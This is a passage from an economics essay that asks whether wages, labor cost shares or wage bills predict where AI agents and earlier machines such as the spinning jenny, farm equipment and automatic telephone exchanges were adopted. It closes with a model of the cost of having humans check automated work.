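Computer programmers score highest, at 0.191, and oral and maxillofacial surgeons lowest, at 0.041. The average is about 0.11, and half of all occupations fall between 0.09 and 0.12.

Lee and colleagues tested how well wages, education and the availability of AI tools account for an occupation's score, using the 681 occupations that had wage and education data. They measured availability with Eloundou's γ and gave more weight to occupations with more workers.

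| What the model includes | Coefficient on log wage | Coefficient on availability | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages and education | 0.036 | – | 35% |
| Availability alone | – | 0.048 | 44% |
| Wages, education and availability | 0.022 | 0.038 | 53% |
| The same, with a separate wage slope for each education level | 0.023 (high school or less), 0.036 (bachelor's), −0.019 (master's or more) | 0.038 | 55% |

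Because the wage is in logarithms, a coefficient of 0.036 means that an occupation with twice the pay scores about 0.025 higher. This difference is large, since the middle half of occupations spans 0.03 on the index. It shrinks to about 0.015 once the model includes availability, so roughly two-fifths of the wage effect arises because well-paid occupations tend to be ones AI tools can already help with.

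These results favor capability over pay as an explanation. Availability alone explains more than wages and education do together, and adding wages and education raises the explained variance only from 44 to 53 percent. Pay still has an independent association with the index, but part of it may reflect capability. The availability ratings describe the tools people expected in 2023. If the ratings are a poor guide to what agents could do in 2026, and if the work they underrate tends to be well paid, the estimated effect of wages will include some of the effect of capability.

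The wage relation also reverses among occupations that need a master's degree or more, where twice the pay goes with a score about 0.013 lower. Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. Highly educated professionals may rely on judgment and unwritten knowledge that is hard to put into a skill file, or they may be able to write their work down but prefer not to, because they want to control how fast others codify it. The researchers think the first explanation is better if the gap narrows as agents improve, and that the second becomes more plausible if it persists.

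Part of the reversal may occur simply because some highly paid people work with their hands. The 20 lowest-scoring occupations include oral surgeons, podiatrists, prosthodontists, dermatologists and general dentists. Controlling for availability should remove some of this effect, but only as far as the 2023 ratings reflect it. Law firms and hospitals may also be less willing than software developers to publish instructions for their agents.

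Lee and colleagues also compare their index with Frey and Osborne's older one by listing the occupations that score high on each. The number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one is 0.33, which they interpret as a sign that agents are going to different occupations from those that earlier research expected. If each list holds about half of all occupations, two unrelated lists would also produce 0.33, because a quarter of occupations would be on both and three-quarters on at least one. Frey and Osborne's estimates therefore seem to be almost no help in predicting which occupations have agent skills, and their finding that low-paid work is most at risk may not apply to agents.

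The index measures how similar O*NET task descriptions are to skill files, not how much work agents do. A skill that runs a million times a day counts as much as one that nobody has used since its author published it. Because the index averages similarity across skills, a task that faintly resembles thousands of them can outscore one that a few match exactly. Industrial production managers score 0.171, almost level with software developers at 0.175, although it seems unlikely that people have built nearly as many agents for running factories as for writing software. The managers' O*NET tasks may just use the same general vocabulary of planning, monitoring and reporting as many skill files.

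Comparisons with other indices raise a similar doubt. The index's rank correlation is 0.56 with Tomei and Teeselink's index and 0.47 with Eloundou's ratings, but only 0.26 with Anthropic's record of actual Claude use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people make the effort to build agents only where the technology works reliably, but will try a chatbot on anything. Alternatively, the index may correlate better with the first two because all three are calculated from task descriptions. The pattern also appears in a separate collection of about 53,000 skills from the Manus marketplace, so it isn't peculiar to GitHub. But the people who publish skills on either site are early adopters, and many companies keep their agents private.

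Finally, the regression uses wages rather than cost shares. It omits the materials and equipment that a task needs, as well as how often firms perform the task. It can therefore test only the wage version of the hypothesis, which it modestly supports among occupations that need a bachelor's degree or less.

### The price of AI is not the price of labor

Anthropic's usage data come closer to measuring the volume of work. They also include AI prices, which are easy to confuse with labor costs because the two tend to rise together.

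In August 2025 Anthropic examined a million records from business customers who pay by the amount of text that Claude processes and produces. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical occupations cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks, yet they were by far the most common. Across broad groups of occupations, a 1 percent higher cost went with about 3 percent more use. Among tasks within the same occupational group and with similar patterns of use, however, a 1 percent higher cost went with 0.29 percent less use, so customers respond only slightly to the price of AI.

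Suppose one task takes $40 of a specialist's time or $1 of AI, and another takes $10 of a clerk's time or 25 cents of AI. Automating the first saves the customer $39, and automating the second saves $9.75. If customers automate both equally often, they spend four times as much on AI for the specialist's task. An analyst who saw only the AI company's bills might conclude that customers prefer tasks on which AI is expensive, even though the price of AI reduces their saving. AI costs more for the specialist's task because that task is longer or harder, which is probably also why the specialist's time costs more.

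Customers also choose better models for better-paid work. In February 2026, Opus was the most capable and expensive class of Claude models. Anthropic (2026) found that among customers who build Claude into their own software, Opus's share of use that month rose by 2.8 percentage points for every extra $10 of hourly wage. In the Claude app, it rose by 1.5 points. App users chose Opus for 34 percent of software developers' tasks and 12 percent of tutors' tasks. Customers might pay for the better model because mistakes in well-paid work cost more to fix, which would fit an explanation based on wages, or because the work is too hard for a cheaper model.

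In a later report, Anthropic counted the tokens in each conversation, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, which determine how much computing it uses. A typical conversation about work from the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many tokens as one from the worst-paid third. It had 1.53 times as many turns, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. People in better-paid occupations ask for things that take more computing, such as apps, which explains about 44 percent of the relation between wages and tokens. The figures cover chat and Cowork, a Claude product for office tasks, but not Claude Code, where agents do much of their programming.

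Doubling the pay for a given task halves the agent's cost relative to the labor it replaces, but a different task that pays twice as much may also need more computing. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour versus $37), but conversations about managers' tasks use roughly 2.5 times as many tokens, so AI is no cheaper relative to labor for the managers' work. Some better-paid work uses far fewer tokens. Pharmacists earn almost three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many tokens.

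The wages in these comparisons are typical of occupations, not what users themselves earn. Anthropic matches each conversation to a task and uses the usual wage of workers who do that task, so a student who asks for help with a program counts as a software developer. The average wage attached to tasks in the Claude app fell from $49.30 to $47.90 between November 2025 and February 2026, mostly because users asked more simple questions about topics like sports and weather, and because coding moved to other Claude products. The drop is not evidence that employers had begun to automate cheaper labor. The results on Opus and tokens come from people who were already using Claude for a task, so they show how much AI these people apply to better-paid work, not which tasks employers automate first.

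### What workers report

A survey of workers avoids some of these problems because it does not depend on one company's customers. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes a nationally representative survey of nearly 14,000 US workers between August 2025 and May 2026. The researchers showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they performed. Those who used AI at work then said which of the tasks it regularly helped them complete.

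AI use is widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but adoption exceeds 50 percent in only 40 percent of occupations and in fewer than 3 percent of individual tasks. Computer and information research scientists use AI most, at 87 percent, and chief executives and personal financial advisors are near or above 80 percent. The figure is 5 percent among animal caretakers and 8 percent among receptionists and information clerks.

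Existing exposure scores explain about half of the variation in AI use across occupations and tasks. This is close to the 44 percent that Lee and colleagues found with different data, which makes both results more believable. The scores are poor at predicting whether a particular worker uses AI. People who have used it for at least six months apply it to more of their tasks, and some workers use it far more than others who do similar work. Pay can't explain these differences if the workers earn about the same, so habit and experience must matter too.

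The largest prediction errors go in both directions. The usual exposure measures predict that 61 percent of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, but only 17 percent do. Adoption is also lower than predicted for one form of checking, examining documents for accuracy and compliance. The St. Louis Fed's researchers link such shortfalls to privacy rules and the consequences of errors. But 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use AI, about twice the predicted rate.

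The survey doesn't compare wages, and its ranking fits more than one explanation. Chief executives are paid much more than receptionists, but they also spend more time on documents and have more freedom to choose their tools. Receptionists fit the share version poorly, because pay is presumably most of the cost of staffing a front desk. However, the survey can't detect full automation. If an employer installs an agent that answers the phone, the receptionist does not "use AI," and a receptionist who loses the job drops out of the occupation's figures. A survey of workers is therefore likely to miss the automation that saves an employer the most labor.

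### AI developers: a low labor share and rapid automation

Companies that develop AI look like a hard case for the share version, because pay is a small part of what they spend. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure and $1.711 billion on staff, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Staff made up about 15 percent of that combined spending and a smaller share of total costs. Yet this low labor share has not delayed automation at the company, where Claude wrote over 90 percent of code contributions in September 2026, as the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported from Anthropic's securities filing.

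This counts against any forecast that ranks companies by their labor share, but it doesn't refute the share version of the hypothesis, which is about tasks. Much of the computing budget goes to training models and serving customers. Writing a program takes little more than a programmer and a computer, so before agents arrived, pay was probably most of the cost of that task, even at a company that spent billions on chips.

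Research on new models is a harder test within the same company, because a single experiment can use a lot of computing. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from none in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. The share version predicts that research would be automated later than coding, and it has been, but this may also be because research is harder for AI. The two figures are also not comparable, because code that Claude writes while an engineer directs every step counts toward the 90 percent but not the 26 percent.

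The wage and wage-bill versions both fit Anthropic easily. In *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, Kabir (2026) calculates from the filing that the company's staff cost an average of $106,920 a month each, including stock. That is about $1.28 million a year, or over $600 an hour in a normal working year. The quarterly bill implies around 5,300 employees and a payroll of nearly $7 billion a year. Anthropic also has the cheapest possible access to its own models and many engineers who know how to use them, so explanations based on capability and ease of reorganization predict the same result as those based on pay.

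However, using agents does not seem to have saved labor. Anthropic's staff costs rose from $489 million in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.711 billion a year later. Stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the later figure, so some of the rise may reflect the value of the company's shares rather than new hires. Over roughly the same period, the amount of code each engineer contributed per day reached more than 45 times the 2024 average. The quantity of code is a poor measure of useful work, but the company seems to have used agents to produce more while its payroll grew. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there, nearly six for every employee, which leaves people with far more output to oversee.

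A low labor share might even hasten automation in a company like this, which spent about $108 million a day on computing. If slow human work left just 1 percent of its computing capacity idle, the company would lose about $1 million a day, close to what an average employee costs in a year. It would then have a strong reason to speed up its engineers' work even if it saved nothing on their pay. The filing does not show whether this was the motive, but the labor cost share may be a misleading guide to automation wherever people control expensive equipment.

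### The test that is missing

Pay and the work vary together in the comparisons of skill files, conversations and occupations. A better test would compare the same task, with the same tools available, across places where wages differ.

Countries are the obvious places to compare because wages vary widely between them and Claude and similar products are sold in many of them. Anthropic reports that people in high-income countries use Claude more, which is what the wage version predicts. But it also finds that users in lower-income countries tend to hand over more of each task, even after adjusting for the mix of tasks. Higher wages should instead lead people to hand over more. Neither pattern is conclusive, because richer countries also have more office work and better computers, and the relatively few people who use Claude in poorer countries are often early adopters with technical jobs.

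*From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) comes closer to the missing test. It uses a survey of European workers to estimate, for each country, how much more likely people are to use AI when their work is more exposed to it. A researcher could compare these estimates with local pay in the same occupations. Among surveyed workers who use a computer, AI users were 13 percentage points more likely than otherwise similar workers to report that some of their tasks had been displaced, and 10 points more likely to report new ones. Lost tasks are a better sign of automation than AI use alone, although workers may be wrong about why their work has changed.

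Company records could provide a more exact comparison. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches employees' use of ChatGPT with their job titles and with the task in each message. A researcher who added pay and location could compare people with the same job at the same firm in offices where wages differ.

An insurer with several offices in one country would be a good place to test whether higher wages lead to more use of AI agents. The law, language and claims software would be the same across offices, and the insurer could give every office the same agent on the same day. Researchers would record the share of claims the agent settles in each office every month. High-wage offices may differ in other ways, such as handling more complicated claims, so researchers would need to compare claims of the same type. A minimum wage increase that affected only some offices would provide a better test,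 because researchers could see whether those offices then gave the agent more work.

Even this would not show which measure of labor cost matters, because higher pay raises all of them at once, as it did in Nissan's factories. To separate the measures, the researchers would need offices that also differ in other ways.

| How one office differs from another | Hourly wage | Labor cost share | Wage bill |
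|---|---|---|---|
| It pays twice as much | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| It settles ten times as many claims | Same | Same | Higher |
| It pays more for outside reports on each claim | Same | Lower | Same |
| It pays twice as much, settles half as many claims, and spends twice as much on outside reports per claim | Higher | Same | Same |

If agents spread faster only in offices with more claims, the wage bill is the better predictor. If offices that spend heavily on outside reports adopt agents more slowly, the labor cost share also matters. The researchers would also have to record where the work goes, because when pay is high in one office, an insurer can send that office's claims to a cheaper office instead of to an agent.

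The same records could also be used to study oversight. High-wage offices pay their reviewers more too, so they save more from each check they drop. If the insurer let each office decide how many of the agent's decisions to review, and high-wage offices reviewed fewer claims of the same type, that would be direct evidence that higher labor costs reduce human checking as well as human execution.

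## Wages and the timing of earlier mechanization

The history of mechanization offers some of the comparisons that are still missing for AI agents. Employers in different countries have paid very different wages for the same task, and sudden events have made workers scarce in one place but not in a similar place nearby. Decades later, researchers can look up who bought machines and when. For each case it helps to know what the labor cost, how long employers took to adopt a machine, and whether a working one existed, because a long delay is not evidence about wages if no machine could do the work.

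### Wages and the invention of machines

Wages can influence automation before any employer buys a machine, because machinery makers have more reason to develop labor-saving models when their customers' workers are expensive. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues tested this idea with patent data in *Induced Automation Innovation* (2024). They searched European machinery patents for terms such as "robot" and "numerical control," ranked technical categories by how often their patents used these terms, and classed every patent in the top 5 percent of categories as automation. The 3,236 companies in their sample produced just over half of the world's automation patents in machinery between 1997 and 2011, counting only inventions with patent applications in at least two countries.

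The researchers had no direct data on what each machine maker's customers pay their workers, so they estimated it. Patents are expensive, and a company usually seeks one only in countries where it expects to sell. The researchers therefore used the countries where each company had patented machinery between 1971 and 1994 as a guide to its markets. They gave larger economies somewhat more weight and calculated

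customers' wage = sum over 41 countries of (country's weight for the company × low-skill labor cost there)

"Low-skill" workers are those without a high-school diploma, and labor cost is measured per hour in manufacturing. Suppose two French companies sell machines in Germany and Japan, where wages start equal. Germany has a weight of 80 percent for the first company and 20 percent for the second. If German wages rise by 10 percent, the customers' wage rises by 8 percent for the first and 2 percent for the second. In their stricter tests, the researchers compared companies from the same country in the same year, so a French recession or tax change that affected both companies could not explain a difference between them.

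When low-skill labor costs rose by 1 percent, companies filed between 2 and 5 percent more automation patents two years later. At those elasticities, a 10 percent rise would mean 21 to 61 percent more automation patents. The same companies' other machinery patents showed no clear response. A general boom in demand for machinery should have increased both kinds, so the difference makes it much more likely that wages were the cause.

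These figures assume that high-skill wages stay the same. When college graduates' pay rose, automation patents fell by about as much as they rose with low-skill pay, probably because graduates program and maintain the machines. In one of the main estimates, the elasticity is 2.97 for low-skill wages and −2.23 for high-skill wages, so a 10 percent raise for everybody would increase automation patents by only about 7 percent. This fits poorly with the simplest wage version of the hypothesis, which predicts that the best-paid work is automated first. Machinery makers were developing replacements for low-paid workers, and they did more of it when those workers' wages rose.

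Wages can also rise for reasons that affect the demand for machines directly, so the researchers looked for a change in policy. Between 2003 and 2005, Germany's Hartz reforms cut long-term unemployment benefits, loosened the rules on temporary work and subsidized the wages of people who were hard to place. Low-skill labor costs stopped rising while high-skill costs kept going up. The researchers compared non-German companies that depended on the German market to different degrees. Automation patents had been growing slightly faster at the more dependent companies before the reforms, but the trend reversed afterwards. From 2005 to 2010, the increase in automation patents was 27 percent smaller at a company with a tenth of its weight on Germany than at a company with none.

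The effect of the German reforms is in the direction the theory predicts, but it looks too large. Low-skill pay in Germany fell by about 12 percent relative to high-skill pay, compared with the rest of the world. A company with a tenth of its market in Germany would therefore face a fall of about 1.2 percent, which predicts roughly 3 percent fewer automation patents at an elasticity of 2.5. Hémous and colleagues consider the reform results consistent with their main estimates, but the 31 percent drop they predict would apply to a company that sold only in Germany. Something other than wages may account for much of the gap between the predicted and observed effects, possibly the Great Recession, which fell in the same period. The reforms are therefore better evidence that wages affect automation than of the size of that effect.

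The study uses hourly labor cost instead of the wage bill, because a country with more low-skill workers might buy more machinery of every kind. It therefore can't show which is the better predictor. Patents also measure what companies invent, which employers may take decades to buy.

### The spinning jenny in three countries

The spinning jenny spread quickly in Britain but hardly at all in France. James Hargreaves, a handloom weaver in Lancashire, developed it in the mid-1760s. It let one person spin many threads at once by turning a single wheel. By 1788 Britain reportedly had 20,070 jennies. France had about 900 in 1790, almost all in state-supported factories, even though its government had obtained a jenny in 1771 and promoted it. There is no record that anyone in India considered using one.

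Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, argues that the reason was the price of labor relative to the price of the machine. He calculates the return on a 24-spindle jenny for a woman who spins at home. The return is the value of *r* that solves

price of jenny = sum over years *t* = 1 to 10 of (labor saved per year − maintenance) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

In his central case, the spinner spins on 250 days a year, for 40 percent of each day, and the jenny triples what she can spin in an hour. It therefore saves her 250 × 0.4 × (1 − 1/3), or about 67 full days of work a year. Annual maintenance costs a tenth of the jenny's price.

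| | England | France |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a jenny | 840 pence | 2,800 sous |
| Pay for a full day's spinning | 6.25 pence | 9 sous |
| Days of pay needed to buy one | 134 | 311 |
| Labor saved per year | 417 pence | 600 sous |
| Maintenance per year | 84 pence | 280 sous |
| Net saving per year | 333 pence | 320 sous |
| **Annual return** | 38% | 2.5% |

Other investments at the time returned about 15 percent, so the jenny was well worth buying in England but a poor investment in France. For India, Allen gets a return of −5.2 percent, so the savings would never have repaid the price. This figure is much less certain, because he had to estimate what a jenny would have cost there and assumed that women earned half of a male laborer's wage. Several other inputs are also rough, including the maintenance cost, which comes from hand-operated spinning machines in India in the 1950s. But when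 Allen varies the hours and the gain in productivity, the return in England ranges from 12 to 59 percent, and the best case for France is 15.3 percent.

Allen also uses these returns to explain why an Englishman invented the jenny. The machine required no new science, but Hargreaves spent about three years perfecting it with a backer's support, and Allen puts the cost at no more than £500. Nobody had a reason to spend that money in a country where spinners would not want the machine.

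In *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, Humphries and Schneider dispute the wage figures behind this argument. They collected records of spinners' output and pay from business accounts, diaries, spinning schools and poor relief, and found that spinning was badly paid and that wages did not rise substantially before the jenny appeared. They also object that the series Allen later used to show rising pay relies on pamphlets written to promote particular branches of the cloth trade.

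Allen's (2018) reply, *Spinning their Wheels*, points out that the records rarely show how many hours a spinner worked, so low earnings may reflect short hours. He adds that pupils in spinning schools and women on poor relief were probably slower than most, and that women already did the hand spinning, so cheap female labor would have made a jenny less worthwhile. Humphries and Schneider answer in *Losing the Thread* with more than 1,500 further observations. They argue that many spinners worked full days when they could get wool or cotton, and that hours hardly mattered to the merchants, who paid by the pound. In their evidence, the rate per pound did not change in a way that would explain the jenny either.

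The argument about hours has little effect on the English result because Allen's formula sets the labor saved each year at two-thirds of a woman's yearly earnings from spinning. The saving is the same for a well-paid spinner who works short hours and a badly paid one who works long hours if they earn the same in a year. Allen estimates that a typical spinner earned 3.2 pence a day in much of the eighteenth century, and he finds that Humphries and Schneider's averages after 1730 agree with this. At that level, the return in England is above 50 percent regardless of hours.

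The comparison with France is less secure, because nobody has collected similar records of French spinners' pay. If they worked longer hours than English spinners, their return would have been higher than 2.5 percent. Other critics objected that a spinner with a jenny would produce more rather than work less, which might make the machine profitable in both countries. Allen accepted that this was more realistic and revised his model, but he still found that the jenny was profitable only in England once he included related work such as preparing the cotton. His explanation of where the jenny spread therefore seems plausible, but the claim that rising pay prompted its invention in the 1760s has much weaker support.

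### Farms that lost their workers

A sudden loss of workers can be better evidence of how labor conditions affect the adoption of machines than a comparison between countries, which differ in many ways besides wages. Hémous and colleagues cite two studies of American farming among the few that test this effect.

Richard Hornbeck and Suresh Naidu's *When the Levee Breaks* (2014) examines the Mississippi flood of 1927. Landowners there relied on low-paid Black workers, many of whom left the flooded counties and did not return. In the following decades, landowners in those counties modernized and used more capital relative to labor than landowners in similar counties that had not flooded. They had not wanted this change and had tried to stop the workers from leaving. Although machines were available, cheap labor had apparently made the old methods more profitable. A flood can also affect farming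 in other ways, such as by destroying old equipment that owners then replace with something better.

*Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), by Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, examines what happened after the US government ended the bracero program in 1964. The program had let Mexican workers take seasonal jobs on US farms, and the government hoped that farm wages would rise once almost half a million of them were gone. Wages rose no faster in the states that had depended on braceros than in those that had not. Growers mechanized instead if a harvesting machine was available for their crop, as it was for tomatoes. Growers of crops without a good machine, such as asparagus, tended to produce less.

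This result shows why a forecast can't rely on labor costs alone. Tomato and asparagus growers lost the same kind of worker at the same time, but they responded differently because the technology available for each crop differed. The result also shows why it is difficult to test the hypothesis with wage records. Growers acted on the prospect of expensive labor, which kept wages from rising noticeably, so a researcher who looked only for a rise in pay before the machines arrived would have found none.

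Hémous and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Shmuel San, which found that the loss of Mexican farm workers led to relatively more innovation for labor-intensive crops. If so, whether a machine is available depends partly on earlier labor costs, so labor costs and machine availability are not fully separate explanations for the timing of mechanization.

Farms were slow to adopt tractors until the Second World War, according to *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019). Real farm wages doubled between 1940 and 1950 after decades of stagnation. Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri identify this increase as the most important reason tractors replaced horses.

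### Telephone operators

Early telephone callers told an operator whom they wanted, and the operator connected the two lines by plugging a cord into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, and a telephone company in La Porte, Indiana, opened the first automatic exchange in 1892. The Bell System, the group of companies under AT&T that ran most US telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in 1919. It replaced its last manual exchange, on an island off California, in 1978.

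This delay is hard to explain by labor costs alone. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, report that operators made up more than half of AT&T's workforce when it was the largest employer in the United States. The company had plenty of capital and manufactured its own equipment. It also knew about the switch, since Strowger had offered it to Bell and, according to Price, received no reply.

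The first 30 years of the delay occurred partly because the early machines were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and concluded that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. Machines took about another decade to match operators for speed and accuracy. In 1917, AT&T's engineers began recommending them for large cities and expected to need 70 to 80 percent fewer operators.

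#### The ties between switching and other work

The other early obstacle was that AT&T had built its business around operators. They timed calls and wrote the tickets the company used to bill customers. They also helped callers who had the wrong number and called the police or a doctor in an emergency. A machine that only connected lines would have done none of this other work.

AT&T therefore needed new telephones, new directories, new ways to monitor calls and sometimes new buildings before it could change the switch. Callers had to learn to dial, and some resented doing work that the company used to do for them. Regulators had to approve new prices. In large cities, telephone numbers began with the name of an exchange, which a caller could say to an operator but could not dial. AT&T printed letters next to the digits on the dial so that callers could enter the first three letters of the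 name.

Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a simple model. Each activity, such as billing, uses switching and one task of its own. Its cost per unit is

cost = 1 − (α ÷ 2) × number of the two tasks automated − β if both are manual or both are automated

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of having them work the same way. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cost is 0.80 when both tasks are manual. Automating only switching raises the cost to 0.85, because the billing department still expects a ticket from an operator. Automating both lowers it to 0.50. The company therefore has a strong reason to automate everything rather than switching alone, but doing so means paying a fixed cost for every task. This resembles the AI chains in Demirer and colleagues' model, where a step is worth automating only together with its neighbors.

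#### Why large cities came first

These changes still do not explain why AT&T took almost 60 years to finish automating after it had a working system. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the rest of the delay mainly to the size of local markets. A telephone exchange with *Q* subscribers has *Q*(*Q* − 1) ÷ 2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has about a billion. In large cities, operators had to reach more of the switchboard, learn more exchange names and pass calls to one another. If the cost of manual service rises in proportion to the number of possible connections, an exchange with ten times as many subscribers saves about a hundred times as much by automating.

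The researchers collected the dates on which cities switched to dial telephone service, mostly from local newspapers. By 1940, 98 percent of the 50 largest cities had at least some dial service. The share was 79 percent for the next 50 cities, 31 percent for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7 percent for the rest. Small exchanges could not switch until the equipment improved or the town grew.

The first telephone companies to automate were independent ones, mostly in small towns, even though the potential savings were greatest in large cities. One reason is that a town with few calls could not easily pay an operator to sit at the switchboard all night. Early automatic equipment also worked best on small networks, because each extra customer made the system more complicated and expensive, so for some time large cities could not get those savings.

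It is less clear how much wages contributed. Price thinks the rise in operators' pay during and after the First World War was probably the main reason Bell changed its mind. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs, a sign of a tight labor market, did not automate earlier. Both can be true, because a national rise in pay would affect every city and so could explain why AT&T began when it did, but not which cities came first. Employment is also only a rough proxy for wages. AT&T was worried about finding enough operators as well as about their pay, since at its rate of growth it would soon have needed most of the young women in American cities.

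Regulators let AT&T raise prices to pay for new equipment, although being a regulated monopoly might have made it slow to cut costs. State-run telephone services elsewhere took about as long to automate. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, and Australia did the same in 1912 and 1991.

#### Who worked at an automated exchange

When a small or medium-sized city changed to dial, the number of operators there fell by almost half, and total telephone employment fell by about 30 percent. The remaining operators were older on average, probably because dial equipment now handled the simple local calls, leaving the difficult ones to operators. The number of managers and quality-control workers increased, although from a low base. Automation at these exchanges therefore reduced the labor needed to do the work while slightly increasing the labor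 spent supervising and checking it. AT&T had a strong reason to keep checking, since callers noticed a wrong number or a dead line at once.

Nationally, the number of telephone operators kept growing because people made more calls. It rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around 1950, then fell to 40,000 by 1984.

### Which measure of labor cost fits

No case supports all three versions of the hypothesis, and the labor cost share does worst.

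| Case | Hourly wage | Labor cost share | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery patents | Fits, but only for low-skill pay | Not tested | Not tested |
| Spinning jenny | Fits, if Allen's figures for France hold | Does not fit | Fits for one spinner's yearly earnings, but not for a whole industry |
| Farms | Fits where a machine existed | Not tested separately | Not tested separately |
| Telephone operators | May explain when AT&T began | Does not explain the delay | Fits the order of cities |

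Spinning is the clearest evidence against the idea that tasks are mechanized first where labor is the largest share of their cost. An English spinning wheel cost a shilling or less, so labor was almost the entire cost of turning prepared cotton into yarn. This was presumably also true in France and India, where spinners kept using wheels. A high labor share made a large percentage saving possible in all three countries, but it did not make the machine cheap relative to a spinner's earnings.

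A large national wage bill wasn't enough to bring about mechanization either. Bengal produced about 85 million pounds of cotton cloth a year in the mid-eighteenth century, while Britain imported about 3 million pounds of raw cotton. Indian spinners earned less than British spinners, but not 28 times less, so their combined pay was probably larger. Since each household would have had to buy its own jenny, the industry's size didn't help any household afford one. Size may still have mattered to inventors. The Dutch Republic also had high wages but no cotton industry, which Allen considers a reason nobody invented the jenny there.

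The wage version is best supported when the task stays the same and its price changes. None of these cases shows that employers automate well-paid tasks before badly paid ones. Spinners, farm workers and telephone operators all earned little, and machines replaced them because engineers had found a way to mechanize their work.

### Where software agents differ

To introduce dial service, AT&T had to install equipment in every exchange and replace every customer's telephone. A software company can copy an agent for almost nothing and update every customer's copy on the same day. With such low fixed costs, a small office can automate a task at about the same time as a large one. The decades that small towns waited for dial service are therefore probably a poor guide to how long small firms will wait for agents.

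Even when an AI agent can be copied, the tasks in a job still depend on one another. An insurer can buy an AI claims agent in an afternoon, but its human adjusters may also calm angry customers, notice a suspicious repair shop or warn a colleague about a missing document. The insurer won't assign these duties to the agent or anyone else if nobody has listed them. Some of them are informal checks, so oversight could shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. But adopting agents requires less redesign than adopting the dial telephone did, because agents can read ordinary documents and use software made for people.

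The largest difference between agents and earlier machines may be how much the people whose work they can do are paid. In the machinery patents, higher pay for college graduates reduced automation because graduates were needed to run the machines. Agents can write programs and draft contracts, so higher pay for programmers and lawyers could now encourage automation instead. Hémous and colleagues suggest that future research could examine how far rising high-skill wages have led to technologies such as AI. Until someone estimates that effect, there is no good reason to apply the elasticity of 2 to 5 to agents, since it describes machines that mostly replaced people without a degree.

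## The cost of checking automated work

When an agent takes over most of a task, paying someone to check its work becomes the main remaining labor cost. Suppose a task costs an employer $100, including $80 in pay. An agent then does the work for $4, and a person checks it for $16. If the agent's price later falls to $1, the employer could look for further savings in the $16 spent on checking or the $1 spent on the agent.

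| | Before the agent | Agent at $4 | Agent at $1 | Agent at $1, half the checking | Agent at 50 cents, full checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | $80 | $4 | $1 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Checking it | – | $16 | $16 | $8 | $16 |
| Everything else | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| **Total** | $100 | $40 | $37 | $29 | $36.50 |

Halving the checking saves 22 percent of the $37, while halving the agent's price again saves about 1 percent. Checking is also an obvious target under the share version of the hypothesis, because reviewers need little besides time, so their pay is nearly the whole cost of a check.

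An employer can sometimes spend less on checking without dropping checks that matter. *From Efficiency to Sufficiency* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems for scoring student essays. One costs more to run but needs less human review, so running and review together cost 7.5 cents per essay instead of 11. But training it takes 8,000 human-scored essays instead of 2,000, at $3 each, which adds $18,000. The savings cover that after about 514,000 essays, so a national testing program might buy this system, while a single school would have to keep reviewing or accept more errors.

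### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini and colleagues, whose model compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result, define the two costs as follows:

cost to automate = entropy of the task ÷ (computing power × accumulated knowledge)

cost to verify = expert wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

Entropy again measures uncertainty. The feedback delay is the time between finishing the work and learning whether it was right. It can be milliseconds for an error that a compiler catches or years for a venture capital investment. A longer delay raises the cost of checking because whoever approves the work is answerable for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the result.

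Firms automate a task when automating it costs less than the wage. They check the output when verifying it costs less than their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for a check. These two thresholds divide tasks into four kinds.

| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent costs less than the wage** | Safe Industrial Zone: agents do the work and people check it | Runaway Risk Zone: agents do the work and nobody checks it |
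| **Agent costs more than the wage** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and checking it costs too much |

The verifiable share is the fraction of tasks in the Safe Industrial Zone. If agents are the cheaper choice for 60 percent of tasks and people can afford to check half of those, the verifiable share is 30 percent of all tasks. The model predicts that more and more tasks will end up in the Runaway Risk Zone because computing power grows much faster than human experience.

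In this model, a higher wage makes more tasks worth automating, but it also makes their output more expensive to check. For example, suppose a task has a cost to automate of 60, a feedback delay of 4, an experience level of 10 and a verification budget of 30, in arbitrary units. At a wage of 50, a person is cheaper than the agent, and a check would cost 50 × 4 ÷ 10, or 20, which is within the budget. Raising the wage to 100, with nothing else changed, moves the task from the Human Artisan Zone to the Runaway Risk Zone, because the agent is now cheaper than a person but a check costs 40, which exceeds the budget.

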